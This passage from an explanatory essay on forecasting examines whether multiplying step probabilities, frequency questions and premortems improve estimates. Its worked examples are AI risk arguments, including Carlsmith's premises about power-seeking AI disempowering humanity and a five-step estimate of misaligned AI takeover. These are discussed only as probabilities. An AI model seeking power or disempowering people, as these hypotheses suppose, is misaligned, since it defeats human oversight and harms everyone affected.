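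Kaufman's best argument for the method is that businesses use it successfully. A website owner who wants to know how many visitors will buy something estimates what share will click, then what share of those will fill in the form, and so on. According to Kaufman, these estimates do much better than a single guess. Unlike forecasters of new technology, a website owner has records of thousands of visitors from which to measure each rate. These rates are automatically conditional because each one counts only the visitors who reached that stage.

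Kaufman also asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and the dispute still rests mostly on individual cases. The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims with 75% confidence that the method gives systematically low answers. The gap between the superforecasters' direct and multiplied estimates for Carlsmith's premises fits that claim but may partly have another cause.

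A more recent exchange shows that calling probabilities "conditional" does little to settle whether they were estimated that way. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower humanity by multiplying the probabilities of five steps: people build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training fails to align them (30%), better methods also fail (30%), nobody shuts the project down after a near miss (40%), and the AI is able to take over (80%). The blogger knew of the fallacy and said that each number assumed the earlier steps. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the blogger had still taken a general "outside view" of each step, when the method requires imagining a specific world in which the earlier safeguards have already failed.

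Suppose that if ordinary training fails, the probability that better methods also fail is 60% rather than 30%, and the probability that nobody shuts the project down is 60% rather than 40%. The product then rises from 2.6% to 7.8%. Harms has no proof that the links are this strong, but the blogger would need a reason to think they are weak.

### Listing routes can make an estimate too high

The same arithmetic works in reverse when someone lists many ways for an outcome to happen. If n independent routes each have probability p, the chance of at least one is

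1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ten routes at 5% each give 40%. If each is really 2%, the answer should be 18%.

Harms gives an extreme case. Someone asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and gives each year a modest-looking 99% chance of survival. Multiplied together, these imply a 63% chance of doom. At 99.9% a year, the chance of doom would be under 10%, but hardly anyone can intuitively tell 99% from 99.9% for the year 2093.

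Routes to an outcome can also overlap. Kaufman's example is a person who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the last two answers imply that the chance of a war is above 50%. So a critic who objects to a chain of steps because there are many other routes to the outcome should likewise separate those routes and give a probability for each.

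### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses all of these problems but still multiplies the probabilities of its premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gives quick estimates for the same premises. Each number is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
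|---|---|---|
| The relevant AI systems are feasible | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look useful | 40% | 90% |
| Their power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

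Soares complained that anyone trying to look reasonably uncertain about n steps will drift towards an overall probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures. This is weak evidence that his estimate drifted in that way, because he gave separate reasons for each step's probability, and those probabilities range from 40% to 95%.

Soares's own answers are more informative. On a version with three premises, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Splitting the argument into six premises lowered the result to 69%, even though Soares was writing about this bias at the time. But that is a drop of only 8 points, and 69% is still about 14 times Carlsmith's figure for the same six premises. Most of their disagreement is therefore about AI, especially how hard alignment will be, and rewriting the list of premises would not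 remove it.

Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to 5%, but this was not an independent check, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent. Using low and high probabilities for the six premises gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith described the product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for other routes. By May 2022 the overall estimate had risen above 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises by about a seventh each (for example, from 65% to 75% or from 40% to 46%) is enough to double the product.

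In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims really are conjunctive. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should have several factors. The forecaster needs to find the divisions the argument actually has and make any hidden common cause a separate premise. If Trump's talent as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, the forecaster should estimate that talent directly. Carlsmith also considered raising the probability of the fifth premise, because the worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the worlds where humanity loses control.

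Soares proposed also listing the requirements for the opposite outcome, as a further test. In an illustrative list, humanity might need 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. The objection is fair, and it applies to both lists. Catastrophe at 5% and survival at 22.5% leave more than 70% unaccounted for, so at least one list must omit many routes to its outcome. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland similarly worried that asking how to avoid catastrophe, rather than how to reach a safe state, may bias readers towards low estimates of the risk.

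### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
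| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
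| All ten | 0.4% |

They admit that "any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%. It would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, the bottom of the range the contest's judges believed.

They reply that they chose steps general enough to cover most routes and that they did condition their probabilities. For example, they assumed that a world with AGI algorithms would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does. They also thought such a world would face more regulation and a greater risk of war, so conditioning lowered some of their numbers.

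The 16% for running costs matters most. It came from a model in which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000, and that hardware would become at most about 100 times more efficient. But researchers have to run algorithms to develop them. If people have already invented AGI and taught it to learn quickly, its demand for computation is probably not at the top of that range, and the conditional probability should be higher than 16%. Even at 50%, the total would be only 1.2%, so a reader who believes the total is 10% has to disagree with several of the steps.

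The 0.4% also applies only to AI that meets the contest's definition. The list includes the robot step because the contest asked about nearly all valuable work, and AI that automates only desk work or AI research would not need that step. The figure does not estimate the chance of dangerous AI either, since, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, cost is irrelevant to an AI that needs to do something catastrophic only once.

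The software steps have progressed the most since 2023. AI agents now carry out long programming and research tasks with little help, so 60% for the algorithms step looks low. If a reader gives both software steps 100% and changes nothing else, the total rises from 0.4% to only 1.7%. Giving the cost step 100% as well raises it to 10%. Cheap robots that can do most manual work do not yet exist, and the five steps about avoiding derailment cannot be confirmed until 2043 because any of them could fail before then.

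The same progress has made Carlsmith's first two premises much more likely to be true, since AI companies already compete to build systems that plan and act. Setting both to 100% would raise Carlsmith's original 5% estimate to about 10%, even with no change in his view of alignment. The four later premises remain uncertain.

### Before trusting a product

A reader should first check whether the number is meant as the probability of the exact path or of the headline outcome. The earlier four-step story ended with a government taking control of an AI company, and its 17% leaves out other routes to that outcome, such as cases where no foreign theft happens but the government takes control anyway.

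The next steps to check are the late ones, where conditioning is hardest. It helps to imagine a news report that the company has automated its programming, research has sped up and a rival has stolen the system, and then to write down what would explain all three. One explanation might be that both governments already treat AI as a weapon. In that case, 50% for the takeover may be too low, and raising it to 75% brings the probability of the whole chain to 25%.

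Merging neighbouring steps and estimating them together shows how much the final probability depends on the number of steps. If the merged estimate is much higher, the reader still does not know which to believe, because a merged step itself describes a sequence of events, and plausibility bias may have inflated its probability. The reader then needs evidence on the individual steps. If a step resembles something people have counted, such as how often companies lose trade secrets, its probability should be based on those records. If the remaining probabilities are all between 40% and 80%, the reader should ask whether they are based on evidence or only on a reluctance to sound sure.

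## Do frequency questions reduce conjunction errors?

Asking "how many out of 100?" often reduces conjunction errors when people judge a longer and a shorter statement side by side. When each person sees only one of the statements, the error often survives, and most scenario readers are in that position. The method takes much less work than multiplying steps, because it changes only the wording of the question. For Linda, the two formats look like this:

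| Statement | Probability format | Frequency format |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | How probable is it that Linda is a bank teller? | Of 100 women like Linda, how many are bank tellers? |
| Feminist bank teller | How probable is it that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist? | Of 100 women like Linda, how many are bank tellers and feminists? |

Someone who has answered "5" for bank tellers has to find the feminist bank tellers among those five, so an answer of 8 immediately looks wrong. In the probability format, it is much easier to miss that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers.

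### Why counts might help

Gigerenzer (1991), a leading critic of Tversky and Kahneman, argued that many errors of judgment disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of single cases. Supporters of this view offer an evolutionary explanation, which is that people have always encountered events one at a time and could keep a rough count of them, but could never observe probabilities directly. If the mind handles counts better for this reason, frequency questions should produce fewer errors than probability questions even when both are equally clear.

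According to the rival nested-sets hypothesis, counts help only because they make it easy to see that one set lies inside another. If so, a probability question that made this equally clear should reduce errors just as much.

*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) adds another explanation, which is that "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "believable" in everyday speech. People who find "feminist bank teller" the more believable description of Linda are not making a mistake. If people read the question that way, asking "how many?" fixes the experimenter's wording without changing how people reason.

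### When people see both statements

Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that asking for frequencies reduces conjunction errors. They told students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65% made the error of giving a higher figure for the second group. When the survey covered 100 men and the questions asked how many of the 100, only 25% made the error. Keeping the percentages but first asking what percentage of the men were over 55 reduced errors to 31%. Both changes together reduced them to 11%.

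The word "probable" cannot explain these errors, since the original question asked for percentages of a surveyed group. The nested-sets account explains them better. Asking about the men over 55 made students think about each group separately before combining them, and errors fell by half even though the format stayed the same.

In 1988 Klaus Fiedler compared probability and frequency formats on seven problems, including Linda. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, errors averaged 73% with probabilities and 23% with frequencies, and a second experiment with five problems gave 70% and 25%. But the format wasn't the only difference, because the probability groups ranked the statements while the frequency groups estimated numbers out of 100. Hertwig and Gigerenzer put the total gap between the formats at about 70 percentage points for Linda, and attribute about 30 of those points to estimating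 instead of ranking.

In a study of what people take "probability" to mean, 18 students in Munich answered the usual Linda problem and were then asked to explain the word to someone who did not speak German well. Fifteen made the conjunction error, and only 7 of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical. Another 20 students answered the frequency version. None of them made the error, and 54 of their 55 explanations of "frequency" referred to numbers. This fits the word-meaning account, although the students explained the words after answering and may have been justifying their answers.

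Hertwig and Gigerenzer then tried to isolate the cause with 98 students in Salzburg.

| Version of the Linda problem | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|
| Frequency question about 200 women who share Linda's features | 13% |
| Frequency question, with Linda described first and then 200 women like her | 20% |
| Frequency question about women like Linda, without saying how many | 16% |
| Probability question about Linda, drawn by chance from 200 such women | 67% |

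Removing the number 200 from the frequency question made little difference, and most people still made the conjunction error when the 200 women were added to the probability question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that asking for estimates explains part of the reduction in errors, and that replacing the word "probability" explains most of the rest.

Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* They pointed out that earlier frequency versions of the Linda problem usually mentioned a group of women, while probability versions did not. In the most direct of their five experiments, they gave each of 193 students one of six versions, some of which mentioned a group of 100 women like Linda.

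| Answer format | Errors with the group of 100 | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by probability | 74% | 71% |
| Estimating a probability | 33% | 68% |
| Estimating a frequency | 31% | 60% |

Mentioning the group roughly halved the errors in both probability and frequency estimates, with no significant difference between the two formats. A further experiment with 182 students used groups of 50, 100 and 279 women. Errors averaged 42% with frequencies and 41% with probabilities, and group size did not matter.

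Small differences in wording may explain much of the conflict with the Salzburg results. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer left out the number of women, they still printed a blank for the total, so students had to supply a group themselves. Neace and colleagues found that 36% of students made the error when the answer sheet had similar blanks ("___ out of ___"), compared with 56% for a plainer frequency question.

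The probability questions also differed. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women but then asked about Linda. In the experiment shown in the table, Neace and colleagues asked about a woman chosen at random from the 100. Their first three experiments mentioned the 100 women but kept the statements about Linda, and 56% to 71% of students who estimated probabilities made the error, close to the 67% in Salzburg. Describing a group seems to help most when the question itself keeps the reader thinking about the group.

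Neace and colleagues found that 56% to 57% of students made errors on a frequency question modelled on Fiedler's, but only about 20% of Fiedler's own participants did so on the Linda problem. Overall, the results favour nested sets over a special talent for counting as the explanation, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

Neace and colleagues also asked students to explain their answers. Students who estimated frequencies were less likely to say that they had judged by how well Linda fitted each description, but no more likely to mention the conjunction rule. One student pointed out that feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers, and admitted not having thought of this earlier. A frequency question can apparently prevent the error without teaching the rule, so a reader who answers one correctly may still make the error when next reading a statement about probability.

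### When each person sees only one statement

Frequency questions can still produce conjunction errors when people don't see both statements. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked one group how many of about 2,000 words in a novel would be seven-letter words ending in "-ing", and another group how many would be seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, yet the average estimates were 425 for the first and 212 for the second. When a single group answered both questions, the averages were 282 and 457, and only 26% of people gave a higher estimate for the "-ing" words.

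Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same with Linda in 1996. Most people who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers obeyed the rule, but when separate groups each estimated one of the numbers, the average was higher for feminist bank tellers. Ralph Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes colleagues who are not friends. In a 1997 experiment in Munich, separate groups estimated on average that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125.

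Kahneman and Hertwig tried to settle the matter through an adversarial collaboration, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They designed the experiments jointly and stated their predictions in advance. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as meaning "either". Kahneman predicted that it would remain, because people would still picture a typical feminist bank teller and judge how well Linda matched. Both expected it to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists".

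The table shows the average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda, from Mellers and colleagues' three experiments. Each person judged only one of the descriptions. In some experiments they also judged other categories, such as high school teachers.

| Description | Experiment 1: one other category | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
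| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment the error appeared with all three phrases. Kahneman had predicted this for "and are", but both sides had expected no error with "who are". Hertwig then proposed removing the other category, and the error disappeared with both clearer phrases, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. For the last experiment Kahneman proposed adding five categories and asking people to rank them all before estimating. The error returned.

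Both sides came to accept that people tend to compare categories when others are listed, and that comparing them makes the error more likely. In the first experiment, about two thirds of people gave two numbers that added up to 100 without being asked to. They seem to have divided the 100 women between the two categories. Kahneman thought that comparing categories encouraged people to judge by fit, while a single category left them free to analyse the phrase. Hertwig noted that the extra categories had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, from 21.4 to 14.3, and had left the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" almost unchanged.

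Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error. Kahneman conceded that some conditions stop people from judging by fit, and that researchers might find more. The experiments show that asking a frequency question is not enough to prevent the error. Because every group answered a frequency question, the experiments can't show whether asking for probabilities would have produced more errors.

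The preregistered replication mentioned earlier, with 1,032 participants, used the design without extra categories (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). Participants' average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig's clearer phrase, "and are feminists", had removed the error in this design in 2001 with about 96 people in each group, but it made no difference in the replication, which had more than 250 in each group.

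The same participants read about James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists, and estimated how many of 100 people like him were Republicans, or were both Republicans and artists. The averages were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for both, so there was no conjunction error. In 2001, the description of James had produced no error in the first experiment but a large one in the second, where the averages were 19.8 for Republicans and 42.7 for both.

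Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James was a weaker version of Linda. Participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. They also thought it less unlikely that James was a Republican than that Linda worked in a bank. Conjunction errors are most common when a very likely detail accompanies a very unlikely one. A scenario can also combine such details, for example by surrounding an unlikely political decision with developments that most readers already expect.

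Even simple questions about shares of a population produced inconsistent answers. On average, one group estimated that bank tellers make up 21.5% of American women, 9.9% of American men and 8.6% of all Americans, although the last figure must lie between the other two. The participants saw all three questions together, which suggests that seeing related questions side by side doesn't help people who fail to connect them.

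### Help with other problems

Frequencies are best known for helping people solve Bayesian problems, which require revising a probability after new evidence. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people has a disease, and that a test detects every case but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 are healthy but test positive. Someone with a positive test therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or 2%. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that 24% of people solved such problems when they were stated in frequencies, compared with 4% when stated in probabilities.

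That is a sixfold improvement, but three quarters of people still get the wrong answer. Bayesian problems also supply every number, so the solver only has to combine them correctly. A reader of a scenario has to produce the numbers, and changing the format adds no information about what they should be.

In *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, Griffin and Buehler (1999) tested frequencies on real forecasts. Students predicted how their own projects would go, either one at a time or as a frequency across a set. When different students made each kind of prediction, both kinds were too optimistic and predicted outcomes poorly. When the same students made both, their frequency predictions were more cautious, though still too optimistic. Griffin and Buehler also studied overconfidence about general knowledge and neglect of background rates, and concluded that frequency predictions were no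 more accurate than probabilities for single events.

Frequency questions may also strengthen a different bias. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. In *Biases of Probability Assessment*, Jones, Taylor Jones and Frisch (1995) asked 170 students to judge both single cases and frequencies. Errors based on how well a description fits tended to be stronger with single cases, but errors based on availability tended to be stronger with frequencies. A second experiment with 165 students confirmed the availability result. This is a concern for scenarios because a vivid story gives readers an example of the future it describes that comes easily to mind.

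### Out of 100 what?

A researcher could in principle count heart attacks among 100 men, but a government takeover of an AI company in 2028 is a single event, with no set of cases to count. Some statisticians define probability as frequency over many repetitions, so they don't assign probabilities to single events. Gigerenzer used this position to argue that people who seem to break the conjunction rule when judging a single case have not broken any agreed rule. Vranas (2000) replied that single-case probabilities make sense and that the rules of probability apply to them.

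Betting gives a simple reason to side with Vranas. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if the government takes over the company, and another pays $10 only if a foreign theft and the takeover both happen. The first ticket pays whenever the second does, so anyone who would pay more for the second would be mistaken, even though 2028 will happen only once.

A frequency question about a one-off event needs something to count. Similar past cases are the most reliable choice. A reader might ask how many of 100 companies with valuable secrets lost them to foreign spies, and look up the answer. But it can be hard to decide which companies are similar enough, and a first superintelligence has no past cases. Readers can also use their own record and ask, "Of 100 claims I have made with this much confidence, how many came true?" This can reveal overconfidence, but claims about 100 different subjects don't form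 nested sets, which seem to be what prevents conjunction errors.

The imagined futures in which every step of a scenario happens are a subset of those in which any given step happens. A reader can therefore ask, "Of 1,000 futures that start like ours, in how many does this happen?" The invented scenario about superintelligence by 2035, with its five steps and table of other routes, shows how a reader could use this question.

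| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Of 1,000 futures that start like ours today, in how many does superintelligence arrive by 2035? | 400 |
| Of those 400, in how many had an American company automated most of its AI research by 2028? | 200 |
| Of those 200, in how many had China stolen the resulting model? | 80 |
| Of those 80, in how many did the rest of the story happen as written? | 20 |

The reader chooses a number for the headline outcome before considering the more detailed story, and no later answer can exceed the one before it. A reader who gave the exact path 400 futures would have to say that superintelligence never arrives in any other way. Counting forwards through the five steps provides another check. Of the 1,000 futures, 500 have the early automation, 200 of those also have the theft, and the three remaining steps reduce the number to 100, 40 and 20. If the two counts give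 different final numbers, at least one of the answers needs to change.

Asking about 1,000 futures instead of 100 lets readers express small probabilities in whole numbers. Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for Carlsmith's premises gives 0.2%, which is 2 futures in 1,000 but only 0.2 of a future in 100. The phrase "start like ours" also needs a date, because readers who count from today will start with different facts than readers who count from the scenario's publication.

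These futures only express the reader's beliefs, since nobody has a sample of them to count. If the story is easy to picture and its alternatives are not, the reader may answer 700 to the opening question. If the proportions in the later questions stay the same, the exact path then gets 35 futures instead of 20, and the answers are still consistent with one another.

None of these experiments used the 1,000-futures wording. Hertwig and Gigerenzer came closest with a problem about the tennis player Boris Becker, adapted from Tversky and Kahneman's question about whether Björn Borg would lose the first set of a match or lose it and go on to win. The error rate was 58% with probabilities and 9% with frequencies. Frequencies can help with a single sporting event when people judge both statements together, but the tennis problem is only a few lines long, and the error rates don't measure whether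 the estimates were accurate.

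## Do premortems correct overconfidence?

Premortems make people less confident in a plan, but researchers have rarely checked whether the lower confidence was more accurate. In a premortem, people assume the plan has failed and explain why, which requires no numbers, unlike multiplying the probabilities of each step or counting how many imagined futures include an outcome.

### Klein's procedure

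The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for teams that are starting a project. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting that opens with a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working independently for a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. Each person reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager later looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

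Much of the benefit comes from giving people permission to say what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023) describes a 2022 class where Klein asked the audience for comments on the day's agenda. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in it.

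Someone reading a scenario alone doesn't have to worry about offending a manager, so a premortem can help them only through its other main idea, that people explain an event better when they are told it has happened.

### The 30% claim

Klein takes this idea from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who called it prospective hindsight. According to Klein, the study found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. Many guides to the method repeat the figure. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, written for contractors at American nuclear sites, changes it to a gain of up to 30% in identifying risks.

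Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. People wrote longer explanations, with more specific incidents, when the event was certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference. Collins, in *The premortem*, puts the increase at about 30% more reasons and points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The extra reasons could be the most important ones or padding, so the study does not support Klein's word "correctly".

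The finding about certainty affects how to word the question. "What might have stopped this by 2035?" moves the reader forward in time but leaves the failure uncertain, while "It is 2035 and this did not happen" makes it certain. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a project leader who made failure certain by telling the team to look into an infallible crystal ball, which showed that their project had flopped.

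Some evidence suggests that people also reason more accurately when they work backwards. In *The inverse forecast effect*, Clarke and Blake (1997) ran two experiments in which people inferred either what had come before a social event or what had followed it, and they were consistently more accurate about what had come before. But in a premortem the leader makes up the failure, so if the project is going to succeed, there is no true cause to find.

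### Effects on confidence

The best-known test is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. They gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak and divided them into five groups. One group did a premortem, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, one wrote a general critique, and a control group did none of these. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group.

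That recovery makes sense for a team, because a plan deserves more confidence once its faults are fixed. A reader cannot fix a forecast by thinking of solutions, so a reader's premortem should stop before that stage.

*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, compared imagining failure with imagining success. Fifty-three students evaluated a plan for responding to a university security breach. One group assumed that the plan had failed completely, another assumed that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the failure group, the only one that differed from the control group. The result is tentative because each group had fewer than 20 students. People who have just read a plan may already be picturing its success, so telling them to imagine success adds little. If so, readers of a scenario may also be picturing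 it coming true.

A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups. A sample this small could have revealed only a large difference, but the result is some reason to think that the effect on confidence does not depend on discussion and would also occur in someone reading alone.

*Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest set of experiments, with 2,345 participants in all. In three preregistered studies and a small pilot, people predicted basketball playoffs, made fantasy football predictions, set themselves health goals or tried to solve anagrams. Some then imagined a bad result and explained it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or had no such task. The premortem lowered confidence,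 most clearly compared with imagining a good result. That comparison may overstate the premortem's effect, since imagining success may itself raise confidence.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that people doing a premortem were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

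Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, and McKinsey Quarterly both say that premortems reduce overconfidence, but the experiments measured only confidence. The flu plan had no outcome to compare with the students' ratings. The basketball and football predictions did have results, so Gandhi and colleagues could have tested for overconfidence, but they only compared confidence between groups.

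### Effects on risk-finding and performance

Other researchers have asked whether premortems help people find risks. Dickinson describes an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa in which 111 auditors from a large accounting firm looked for signs of fraud. Those who used a premortem identified more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed.

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closest to comparing people's answers with real events. The study randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a historical case, so a panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, could check which teams had named the unexpected problems that actually occurred.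 Collins reports that the premortem teams named more of these problems, and more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible.

This is better evidence than a count of reasons, but it comes from only about 20 teams and from a case that ran into serious trouble. Assuming failure is a good way to find the causes of a failure that happened. To test whether it also leads people to expect trouble that never comes, researchers would need to give teams some historical projects that went well and see how pessimistic they became.

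Records from real projects have a similar gap. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, which took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total. In the projects that later drew up a formal list of risks, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem and the rest from a later review. But the premortem always came first, so participants could name the obvious risks before the review began. An entry on the list also shows only that managers took a risk seriously, not that it happened.

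The most direct evidence that premortems improve results comes from *Premortem light* (2016), a field experiment in which 48 members of an officer-training programme at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six outdoor challenges. Each team used a short premortem on three challenges and its usual way of checking plans on the other three. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer overall.

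It is less clear that assuming failure caused the effect. In a laboratory experiment at the same university, 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task. Those who did a premortem gave no more reasons or solutions than those who described the worst case. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem group did give more reasons.

Newer work has not settled this. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) studied 119 three-person teams that solved puzzles. Before starting, some teams discussed five questions about the results they wanted, what could help or hinder them, and what they planned to do. Average results suggested that this discussion improved performance. The other teams had no such discussion, and no team did a premortem, so the benefit may come from any structured look ahead.

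### Adapting the question for a reader

Premortems are, in principle, easy to adapt from plans to forecasts. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) recommends that experts make a judgment, imagine that it has turned out to be wrong, and individually write down why. Outsiders have also used premortems on other people's plans. In an article for the Atlantic Council, one of the writers recalls leading a team that reviewed American military strategies from 2002 to 2007. The writer says that the team and the strategies' sponsors learned something new from the premortem in each of a couple of dozen reviews. This is a user's recollection and doesn't compare premortems with other methods, but the team was in much the same position as a critical reader.

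The basic premortem question for a scenario is, "It is the story's last year and this did not happen. Why?" "This" should refer to the headline outcome. The invented scenario about superintelligence by 2035 had a 2% chance of following its exact path, so a reader who assumes that the path failed is assuming something that was already 98% likely, and could explain the failure just by saying that a theft in the story never took place. A more useful version is, "It is the end of 2035 and nobody has built superintelligence. Why not?"

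The reader should write down a probability before starting, then spend a few minutes listing reasons the forecast might fail. The reader cannot get a new probability from the list alone, because the same explanation can fit very different forecasts. Suppose a reader decides that a shortage of chips or electricity would be the cause in half of the futures without superintelligence. The shortage then accounts for 15 percentage points if those futures have a 30% chance, and 30 points if they have a 60% chance.

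To get a probability, the reader has to return to the present and judge how likely each obstacle is. Take a reader who began by giving superintelligence by 2035 a 70% chance, leaving 30% for everything that could prevent it. The reader sorts the failures by main cause, so that none overlap:

| Main reason there is no superintelligence by 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Automated research brings much smaller gains than expected | 20% |
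| Governments stop the largest projects | 12% |
| Companies run short of chips or electricity | 10% |
| Something else | 8% |
| All reasons | 50% |

The reader now puts failure at 50% and success at 70%, which cannot both be right. Either the obstacles are less likely than they look or the first estimate was too high. If the reasons for failure had added up to 30%, the estimate would not have needed to change, however long the list was.

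The side effect that Gandhi and colleagues found could matter here too. A reader who has defended a scenario in public may blame its failure on an earthquake or a surprise election, and so protect the idea behind it. To counter this, the reader could include at least one explanation in which the scenario's central assumption was false, though no experiment has tested this remedy.

### A method built for one's own plans

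Premortems suit project teams better than they suit readers. A team has inside knowledge, such as how fast an algorithm runs on a laptop, and it can act on what it finds. Its errors also tend to be in a known direction. McKinsey Quarterly cites studies in which project leaders were overwhelmingly overconfident, so lowering their confidence will usually move them in the right direction. But Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend premortems for national security strategy, warn that some participants may use them to weaken a plan in a futile effort to remove all risk.

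Readers of a scenario may be too confident or too sceptical. A premortem would make the error worse for a sceptic who has multiplied the probabilities of the steps and stopped at 2%. That reader needs the opposite exercise, which is to assume that superintelligence has arrived by 2035 and explain how, preferably by a route the scenario left out.

A two-sided premortem doesn't require knowing in advance whether the forecast is too high or too low. In one of their prompts, Reber and colleagues asked language models to suppose that the consensus forecast had proved badly wrong, and to consider both that it was too high and that it was too low. Their experiment examined which questions the models would name, not confidence, and it involved no human readers. But people could easily use the same wording.

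### When the failure becomes a vivid story

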